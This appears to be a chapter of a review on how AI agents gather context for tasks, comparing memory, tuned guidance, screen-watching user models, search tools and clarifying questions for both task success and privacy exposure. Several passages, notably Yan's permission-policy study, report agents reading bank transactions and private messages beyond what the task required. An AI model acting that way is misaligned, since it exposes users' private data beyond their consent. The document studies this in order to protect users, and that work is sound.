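In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) wrote guidance by trial and error. A model invents ten bugs in a project, tries to fix each one, judges its attempts and edits the guidance wherever they fell short. After three to five rounds, each project has up to 3,000 characters of guidance. For the web framework Django, directions about particular files replaced general rules such as running the smallest relevant test first.

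The test of the guidance used 500 coding tasks and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, and varied how many steps the agent could take. The figures for 200 steps are averages of four trials, and the others come from one trial each.

| Steps allowed | Solved with no guidance | Solved with general guidance | Solved with tuned guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24.4% | 21.8% | 24.2% |
| 50 | 27.6% | 29.8% | 23.4% |
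| 100 | 23.6% | 29.6% | 30.8% |
| 200 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 33.0% |

Without guidance, the agent did no better with a higher step limit, even though it used 2.3 times as many tokens with a limit of 200 steps as with 25. With tuned guidance, it solved more tasks as the limit rose beyond 50. At 50 steps, it did worse with tuned guidance than with general guidance, probably because the tuned guidance set out a longer procedure that it didn't have enough steps to finish.

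At 200 steps, the agent with the tuned guidance solved 29% more tasks than the unguided agent but took in 56% more text, about a fifth more for each task it solved.

Shepard and Albrecht think the guidance mainly helped the agent find the right file. In many of the 31 tasks that only the tuned agent solved reliably, the problem report named one part of the software and the fault was in another. A colleague with years on the project would know about such connections. But the researchers didn't test this explanation by removing the directions to files and keeping the rest of the guidance.

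The guidance also didn't work for every model. NVIDIA's Nemotron solved 28.4% of the tasks with no guidance, 27.0% with guidance tuned on Nemotron and only 13.2% with guidance tuned on Qwen. With Qwen's guidance, it often wrote about what it would do instead of doing it. Facts about a project should be equally true for both models, so the tuning must have also produced advice suited to Qwen's habits. A user who switched to a different agent might have to tune the guidance again.

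### Reusing earlier tasks

Much of a human assistant's advantage comes from having arranged similar trips before. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents also benefit from earlier work. They recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5 working on 1,100 coding tasks, then gave five agents 376 related tasks. In the main test, the researchers picked out the relevant earlier task themselves and supplied a summary averaging 217 tokens.

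| Model | Tasks solved without and with the summary | Tool calls per task without and with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7%, 23.4% | 44.7, 36.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 22.6%, 23.9% | 28.9, 27.4 |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 16.2%, 21.5% | 52.1, 44.0 |
| GLM-5 | 18.4%, 19.4% | 45.3, 41.4 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 19.7%, 22.1% | 53.2, 45.7 |

Every agent solved more tasks and made between 5% and 19% fewer tool calls. The common-ground explanation predicts this result, and no other trial of memory or instructions covered here shows it as consistently. But tool calls, like turns, are only a rough measure of how much an agent read. In at least 113 of the 376 tasks, a single code change had fixed both the earlier problem and the later one, so some summaries may have nearly revealed the answer.

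The benefit depended on having the right summary. In a smaller test on 99 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 26.3% with no memory and 34.3% with the correct summary. When it had to choose from all the summaries, it found the right one for only 36% of tasks and solved 22.2%, fewer than with no memory. When it could search the full records, which averaged about 25,600 tokens each, it again solved 26.3%, and the cost per task rose from $0.79 to $0.98.

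A poorly organised memory therefore gives an agent one more place to search. An agent looking for the Lisbon hotel might open its notes on Porto and Madrid first and still have to go through the mailbox. Software for searching memories can help. One such product, Supermemory, raised success to 30.3% and cut the cost to $0.58.

### Preferences learned over many tasks

Coding projects have few personal preferences to remember. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ordering deliveries, choosing local services and booking travel for 56 invented users with more than 2,000 preferences. Evidence of these preferences was scattered through past conversations and records of what each user had browsed, ordered and reviewed. Many of the records were irrelevant, and some preferences changed between tasks.

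The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 50.3% of attempts when it had the user's full history, 45.4% when it kept its own notes instead, and 43.0% when it searched stored records.

Compared with using the full history, 17 of 27 model configurations did worse when searching stored records, but 14 of the 27 did better with notes. The results therefore support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that most models do worse with memory only for searching stored records. The five strongest configurations did worse with both kinds of memory, perhaps because they could already make good use of the full history and the notes left things out.

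Giving the agents each user's true preferences wasn't enough either. With them, the Claude models averaged 51.2% and the DeepSeek models 52.7%, while most other families stayed below 50%. Agents often chose a popular or highly rated option over one that suited the user. They did even worse when a preference depended on something they still had to find out, with the Claude models averaging 27.4% on those tasks, compared with 46.0% on ordinary ones.

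So an agent with an excellent memory of the user's travel habits could still book the highest-rated hotel in Lisbon. The exact rates may not carry over to real people, because a language model played the users, or to the stronger models released since. The trial also didn't measure whether memory reduced the number of records that agents opened during a task.

### Models of the user built from activity

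Some systems learn about the user by watching them work. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) explicitly presents this as a way to build common ground. The software takes screenshots, and a model transcribes them. A second model turns the transcript into short statements about the user, each with a confidence score, and revises them as new evidence arrives. From a message thread, for example, it might infer with high confidence that the user is going to a wedding, and with less confidence that they need to rent a suit.

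In their example, an author types "help me with this section". An ordinary chatbot has to ask which section, but the user model supplies the draft on screen, the co-authors' comments and the papers the author has just read. Such a system might also supply the user's complaint about the noisy hotel in Lisbon, which a mailbox search for "Lisbon" would miss if the message didn't mention the city.

Shaikh and colleagues first built models of 18 people from their recent email. The participants judged 76% of the statements in these models accurate, including all those with the highest confidence score. Five other people then let an assistant based on the system watch their screens for five days. They found a meaningful number of its suggestions useful, and two asked to keep it.

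Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Personalization*, built a desktop assistant called Coco that monitors the screen in a similar way and learns when to offer help. Ten people used it for a week, and its average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. F1 combines the share of Coco's offers that users welcomed with the share of their needs that it detected. On the first day, six of the ten received no suggestion they found helpful, but by the end all six had received one.

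The study had no comparison group, so part of the rise could have come from people getting used to Coco. The score also counted a missed need only when the user asked for help directly. In separate tests with simulated users, however, the record of earlier activity seemed to help. When Coco adapted by rewriting its instructions, removing that record lowered the score for all three models, in one case from 0.483 to 0.388.

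These results concern accurate statements and well-timed offers. They don't show that an agent with such a model would open fewer files when the user asks for something.

### Better search

An agent may know what it is looking for and still read widely because it can't find it. In *CodeGrep*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to search a project and give a coding agent a short list of files. They left the coding agent unchanged and used 500 tasks to compare CodeGrep with two existing search tools: BM25, which ranks files by matching words, and Jina, which compares meanings.

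| Search tool | Precision of its file list | Tasks solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.8% | 631,000 |
| BM25 | 0.375 | 25.2% | 763,000 |
| Jina | 0.445 | 25.8% | 587,000 |
| CodeGrep | 0.677 | 27.0% | 514,000 |

With CodeGrep, the agent solved six more tasks and used 19% fewer tokens on those it solved. It used 15% fewer tokens on the 96 tasks it solved both with and without CodeGrep, which is the fairer comparison. BM25 worsened the results, apparently because the agent spent effort on irrelevant files. Chen and colleagues infer that a search tool must reach a certain level of precision before it helps. Three tools are too few to locate such a threshold, but precision seems to have mattered more than recall here, since CodeGrep found a slightly smaller share of the needed files than Jina did.

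In one task, Django crashed when a user added a certain kind of field to a database. Without CodeGrep, the agent took 74 actions and used 3.2 million tokens. It searched for "oauth2", a word from the user's report that doesn't occur in Django's code, and accessed 13 files, none of which contained the fault. It never produced a fix. When CodeGrep supplied three likely files, the same agent opened the right one on its sixth action and finished after 15 actions and 307,000 tokens.

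To read less, the agent needed to know where to look, but it didn't need to know more about the user, since the user's request was the same both times. A long-serving colleague would also know where to look, so the result fits both the common-ground explanation and the view that poor tools are to blame.

The token counts appear to cover only the coding agent, not the searching CodeGrep does before it answers, which can take up to 24 tool calls. In a mailbox, a similar tool could keep the clinic's letter from the agent that books the hotel, but the tool itself might still open the letter.

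### Whether memory only moves the reading

The same problem affects most of these remedies. If an agent reads less during a task because something else read more beforehand, the user's total exposure may have grown.

| Remedy | What somebody had to read or record first |
|---|---|
| Context file written by a model | The project's files |
| Guidance tuned by Shepard and Albrecht | The project's structure, plus about 22 model calls in each round of practice |
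| Summaries used by Zhu and colleagues | Full records of 1,100 earlier tasks |
| Memory in *VitaBench 2.0* | Each user's new conversations and activity records, before every task |
| User models and Coco | The user's screen while they work, or their recent email |
| CodeGrep | 67,074 records of other agents at work |

For public code, collecting this data mainly takes computing time. Collecting the equivalent for a personal assistant would be far more sensitive, because a developer training a mailbox version of CodeGrep the same way would need thousands of records of agents searching people's mail.

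Suppose an agent opens *R* items per task without a memory and *r* items with one, and that building the memory takes *B* items. Over *n* tasks, the memory reduces total reading only if

*n*(*R* − *r*) > *B*.

In a hypothetical case, a memory cuts the reading for a trip from 40 emails to 5. The people in *EmailValet* received about 39 messages a day, so a system that read all their new mail to maintain the memory would read about 14,000 a year. With 35 fewer emails to read per task, they would have to give the agent more than 400 such tasks a year before the memory reduced its total reading.

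The calculation changes when an agent only keeps notes on tasks it has already done. It already opened those emails to do the tasks, so *B* is close to zero and the notes can save reading from the next trip onwards. The objection is therefore much stronger against continuous capture than against memory of past tasks.

Counting items also understates what capture can reveal, because a system that watches the screen all day can combine harmless records into a sensitive conclusion that none of them contains. It also has no task yet against which somebody can judge its reading, unlike an agent that opens a letter while arranging a trip.

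Filters only partly solve this. Shaikh and colleagues include one that compares new information with what the user normally shares and can block, for example, a bank password. But a model has already transcribed the screen by then. The filter also uses stored statements about the user to determine what is private, such as the researchers' example that a professor discusses money only with his spouse.

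### Reviewing a memory once and reusing it

Defenders of memory can reply that users can supervise it more easily than repeated searching. Shaikh and colleagues let users see, edit and delete statements about themselves, and Shao and colleagues recommend similar controls. The user going to Lisbon could delete a statement about the medical appointment once, instead of hoping that every future agent avoids the clinic's letter. They could also correct the entry about the hotel. Reviewing the entries would show them what information the agent has about them, which ordinary searching doesn't show.

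This is a good argument for short, readable memories, but they help only if people read them. Participants in *EmailValet* rarely opened the log of their assistants' actions. Deleting a statement may also leave the screenshots or emails that supported it, and the system could draw the same conclusion from them again. Memories that users have reviewed can still go out of date, as the VitaBench users' preferences did.

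Both groups also want the observation to happen on the user's own computer, as it did with Coco's observer during the week-long study. This limits who else can see the data, but not how much is collected. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that observing more helps an agent personalise better but also exposes more sensitive information.

### Tracked data as "übercommon ground"

In *Common ground in artificial intelligence applications*, Diedrichsen (2025) argues that developers build modern AI applications around the idea of common ground. Diedrichsen coins the term "übercommon ground" for information that companies track from people's online activity. The companies use this information to improve the user's browsing, but may also pass it on without the user's consent.

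The term is useful because it distinguishes data recorded about a user from knowledge the user and the assistant share, while a phrase like "the assistant knows you" could mean either. Tracked data can serve some of the same purposes as common ground, such as letting a user make a shorter request. But the user may not know what the system has recorded, so the knowledge can remain one-sided. The data may also reach companies the user has never dealt with, whereas ordinary common ground belongs to the people who share it.

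Diedrichsen writes mainly about social media and virtual assistants. Much of this criticism doesn't apply to a memory that stays on the user's computer and is open to inspection. It applies more directly to a service that learns about the user from connected accounts and keeps what it learns on a company's servers. The human assistant also learned about the user by reading years of their mail, but the user gave that access to one person, knew roughly what that person had seen, and could ask them to keep the appointment private.

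## Trials of asking the user

Agents with memory and search tools can find missing context by reading. They could instead ask the user, for example, which hotel they want, and avoid opening any email. In trials where agents could ask, the answers usually helped them succeed. It is mostly unknown whether the agents also read less, because researchers counted questions, steps and finished tasks but not the material that agents opened.

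### Gaps in long tasks

*LHAW* started with detailed requests for office work, coding and tasks that use online tools. A language model chose which details of the goal, constraints, inputs or background to remove. One payroll request, for example, lost the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The agent still knew which files to use, but not what to do with them.

The model scored each piece for criticality (how much harm a wrong value would do) and guessability (how easily an agent could recover it), and ranked the pieces by

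priority = criticality × (1 − guessability).

An input file that an agent could find by listing a folder had a guessability of 0.5, while the required name of an output file had a guessability of 0. On this scale, the dates of the Lisbon trip might get a priority of 0.5, because they are in the calendar, and a spending limit that isn't written down might get a priority of 1.

These scores were only estimates, so the researchers also ran agents on the shortened requests with nobody to ask. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if every attempt failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agent reliably succeeded.

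The researchers then let agents question a simulated user. On the tool-use tasks, five models solved 8% to 14% of the outcome-critical requests without a user to question and 52% to 76% with one. On the benign requests, they solved 90% to 100% without a user and 85% to 100% with one, so asking barely helped.

"Benign" describes only the result, though. An agent that found the usual hotel by opening forty emails, including the clinic's letter, would still have filled a benign gap. The researchers didn't report how much the agents opened, so their work doesn't test the claim that asking questions leads agents to open less.

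GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both solved 32 percentage points more of the tool-use tasks when they could ask the user questions, but GPT-5.2 gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet. The researchers also gave Sonnet different descriptions of the user. The scores below give partial credit for unfinished tasks.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Rise in score, in points | Rise per question |
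|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |
| Working on something else, but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Very busy, and not to be disturbed over details | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |

Sonnet asked the busy user fewer than half as many questions as it asked the waiting one, and lost about a third of the benefit. Under the search-or-ask formula, an agent should search longer before it interrupts a busy user. Sonnet may have searched longer, or it may have guessed, since its instructions allowed reasonable assumptions about minor details.

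### Facts that change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents choose their questions when they can ask only a few. It used Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. The agent received a request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knew several facts missing from both.

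Optimisation software calculated how much each missing fact mattered. A plan has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. For any other plan, the loss is the gap between its result and the best possible result, divided by the best possible result, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact *h* is true must choose one plan for both possibilities, so the cost of not knowing is the loss of the safest plan in its worse case:

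regret(*h*) = min over all plans of max(loss if *h* is false, loss if *h* is true).

Suppose the user going to Lisbon wants the shortest walk to the fair. One hotel is 10 minutes away and costs €180 a night, and another is 13 minutes away and costs €140. The agent doesn't know whether the employer has a limit of €150 a night. If it books the nearer hotel and the limit exists, the loss is 1. If it books the farther one and there is no limit, the loss is 3/10, or 0.3. Booking the farther hotel is safer, so the regret is 0.3 and the question may be worth asking. If the possible limit were €200, the nearer hotel would be best either way and the regret would be 0.

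The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In one task, a vehicle had to return earlier than the time given in the records. Not knowing this led to a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knew only the records, but 0.007 for an agent that knew all the other missing facts.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the facts that mattered with "twins", facts that sounded just as important but didn't change the best plan, such as a second vehicle's early return. Before making their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions had learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This small difference disappeared on the larger tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.2 questions per task on most of these but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

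Across all four models, 58% to 98% of first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the agents had every fact from the start, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

Tang and colleagues didn't measure how much of the records the agents read. They also deliberately kept the missing facts out of the records, so the agents couldn't have found them by reading. Their results apply to the unrecorded spending limit but not to the hotel with eleven confirmations.

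### Looking before asking

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring exploration. They shortened 500 reports of software problems and had GPT-4o play a user who knew the full report and which files needed changing. All six models solved significantly more problems when they had to ask questions than when they couldn't ask any. When it had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did when given the full report.

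Asking the user questions didn't reduce the number of steps the agents took. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 65 steps without questions and 75 with them. It asked about four questions per problem, so the questions alone can't explain the ten extra steps. Qwen 3 Coder took about 65 steps either way. These figures don't support the claim that asking reduced reading. They don't show that it increased reading either, because steps also include editing and testing, and an agent with better information may get further into the work.

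Qwen 3 Coder sometimes explored the code until it found the files to change, even though the user had already identified them. An agent that does this might ask for the name of the Lisbon hotel, get an answer and still open all eleven confirmations.

The Claude Sonnet models explored first and asked only about what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from its four questions as Qwen got from six. Exploring first is a good way to ask the user fewer questions when the code is public, but in a mailbox it would involve reading private messages.

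Some reading may be unavoidable, because an agent often discovers a gap only by looking. For example, the agent can't ask "March or August?" until it has seen both Lisbon entries in the calendar. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five necessary details in each of 300 coding and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to rely on the request alone.

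Exploring didn't solve the whole problem. Four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when they had complete information, but 5% to 39% when they had to decide what to ask. Trinh and colleagues measured what share of the missing details agents asked about and what share of their questions were relevant, but not how much of the database the agents had to read first.

*HiL-Bench* also showed that training can improve these choices. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a kind it hadn't trained on. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured which kinds of missing information affect success in software tasks and trained a model to ask about those.

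### When an answer helps most

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 of the shortened requests from *LHAW*, then supplied the missing information at a fixed point in the task, whether or not the agents would have asked for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the tool-use tasks.

| When the agent got the missing information | Request left out the goal | Request left out an input |
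|---|---|---|
| In the original request | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

For the Lisbon trip, the agent should therefore find out early whether "sort out" includes booking. It could probably wait a little longer to ask where the passport scan is. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway through a task, though by then it raised success by only three points. The pattern also varied by type of task. On the coding tasks, even answers that arrived 90% of the way through were better than none.

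Gulati and colleagues measured wasted work by counting the actions an agent took before the answer arrived that it didn't take when it had the full request. On office tasks, these made up none of the actions before the answer when it came 10% of the way through, and 21.7% when it came at 90%. This suggests that an early answer can prevent some unnecessary searching. But the measure counts actions, not the material they return, and the researchers note that some "wasted" actions were useful exploration. Whether early answers shrink the footprint is still untested.

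The timing of a question affects privacy because the user's answer can't undo reading the agent has already done. In 300 sessions where models chose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. An agent that waits that long to ask about the hotel may already have searched the mailbox for it.

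### Permission rules written in advance

A user could also decide beforehand what the agent may open. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting email, travelling to the airport and wrapping up the trip. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond them. Two of those seven only involved reading: recent bank transactions, to help with the trip budget, and private messages.

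One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Outcome | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules in advance |
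|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read bank transactions | 12 of 34 people | 18 of 44 | 17 of 35 |
| Agent read private messages | 12 of 34 people | 19 of 44 | 19 of 35 |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The rules prevented the unnecessary reading for only some of the 35 people. Ten chose "never" for private information, which blocked the agent's attempts to read the bank transactions and the messages. Two chose "allow". The other 23 chose "ask", and when the agent asked, 15 let it read the transactions and 17 let it read the messages.

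The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer unnecessary actions than the group that approved everything, after statistical adjustment. The difference between the groups with rules and with the model was smaller and less certain. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control.

People may have approved more because nothing real was at stake, and Yan can't say why those with rules approved the most. "Never" also worked unusually well in this script, because no required action involved private information. For the Lisbon trip, the same rule might stop the agent from reading the clinic's letter but also from finding the hotel confirmations. Yan suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient, the amount or the type of data. For example, the user could allow mail from airlines and hotels but forbid anything from a clinic.

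Unlike the other trials, Yan's experiment recorded whether the agent read private data. But the agent followed a script, so when it was refused, it couldn't look elsewhere or ask for the fact it needed. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* points out that it is also hard to limit an agent's access without burdening the user when nobody yet knows what data the task will require.

### Fewer interruptions

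The most obvious objection to asking users questions is that it interrupts them. An agent booking a trip would take up much of the time it was supposed to save if it asked separately about the dates, flight, hotel, passport, payment and spending limit.

The agent could ask several questions at once, as human assistants did in their daily meetings. But a single batch at the start would miss whatever the agent discovers only by looking. For Lisbon, two batches might work better. After checking only the calendar, the agent could write, "Is this the March fair? Should I book the flights and hotel, and is it the same hotel as last time?" Once it has prices, it could ask about the early flight and the spending limit together. None of these trials compared batches with single questions. In *LHAW*, a model that graded the agents' questions often marked down messages that combined several, so the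 agent should at least number them.

The agent's software could also ask questions while the user is still typing. Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Prompting Assistant*, built a tool that does this, asking about likely gaps in the request. They tested it on 100 coding tasks from *HiL-Bench*, with language models simulating the users. The simulated users dealt with 4.5 to 13 percentage points more of the gaps than when they were asked only after finishing the request. The tool worked best when it reminded them of things they had left out.

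A user who had just typed "Sort out my Lisbon trip" could answer "Which trip?" in a second, before going into the meeting and before the agent had opened anything. Real users might find such questions more annoying than simulated users do. The test ended with the request, so it can't show whether an agent would have read less afterwards.

### Questions the user can't answer

Users don't always know the answer. In Vijayvargiya and colleagues' trial, DeepSeek's model often asked the simulated user about details of the code that someone reporting a problem wouldn't know. The user going to Lisbon may not remember a passport number or what the travel policy allows.

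People also leave out facts they know. In a study by Tang and colleagues, 19 people played the operator with the missing facts written in front of them. In 43% of their replies to a wrong plan, they rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would have corrected it. A standard simulated user did this in 7% of replies. Trials with simulated users may therefore make asking look more effective than it would be with real users.

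An agent can sometimes ask where to find information instead of asking for the information itself. "Which folder is your passport scan in?" is easier to answer than "What is your passport number?", and the answer could save the agent from searching the other folders. In the coding trial, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 67% of the problems where it had asked which files to change and 61% of the rest. The model chose when to ask, so the difference may have other causes.

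When an agent asks the user to choose, it should list the options in the question. Ning and colleagues found that agents phrased their questions well but sometimes left out options already visible on the screen, such as the available seats. A user can answer "06:00 direct, or 09:30 with a change?" in one word, but has to search for the flights if the agent only asks "Which flight do you want?"

### Asking before opening private sources

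Agents may also waste questions on things they already know or could easily find. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. Only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and the rest were not about any requirement. Some of the repetition was probably useful confirmation, because agents often checked with users who had asked to review an action first.

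Some designers deal with this by forbidding such questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives its question-writing model the rule "Do not ask about data retrievable from tools." The rule makes sense for a ticket number in an airline's system. But the Lisbon hotel is also retrievable, so the agent would have to search the mailbox for it, even though the user could name it in two words.

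A better rule would consider how private the source is. The agent could check the calendar without asking, but before searching old mail it could write, "Which hotel would you like? Or I can search your mail for earlier bookings." The user might reply, "Not the river one again, it was noisy." That answer is more useful than all eleven confirmations, and the agent can get it without opening the clinic's letter.

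Yan's participants could only allow or refuse an action, and most of those whose rule was "ask" allowed the private reading. A prompt that also let them type the information the agent was looking for might lead to less reading, but Yan's study did not test that. The agent would also need to recognise a private source before opening it, which is easier for a folder of bank statements than for one letter in a general mailbox.

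### Assumptions the user can correct

An agent can state its assumptions and carry on instead of waiting for the user to reply. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes one test setting in which the agent is told that the user will correct an answer that misses the point, so it can answer sooner and revise later.

For Lisbon, the agent might write, "I've assumed you mean the March fair and reserved the river hotel, which you can cancel free until Friday. I found no spending limit in the travel policy." The user can then object to the hotel. People also seem to value being told what an agent couldn't find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), half of the 12 participants wanted more help understanding when and why an agent had failed to find something, and one ranked a design first because it showed this.

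Corrections did help in Ask2Decide. The four models' plans had average losses of 0.60 to 0.98 at first, and 0.42 to 0.62 after up to two revisions. But many plans still failed, and people often rejected a plan without explaining why. So if the user only replies "not that one", the agent should ask what was wrong.

By the time an agent states an assumption, the user can no longer prevent any reading that led to it. The agent could avoid this by first saying where it plans to look: "I'll check your calendar and messages from airlines and hotels, and nothing else."
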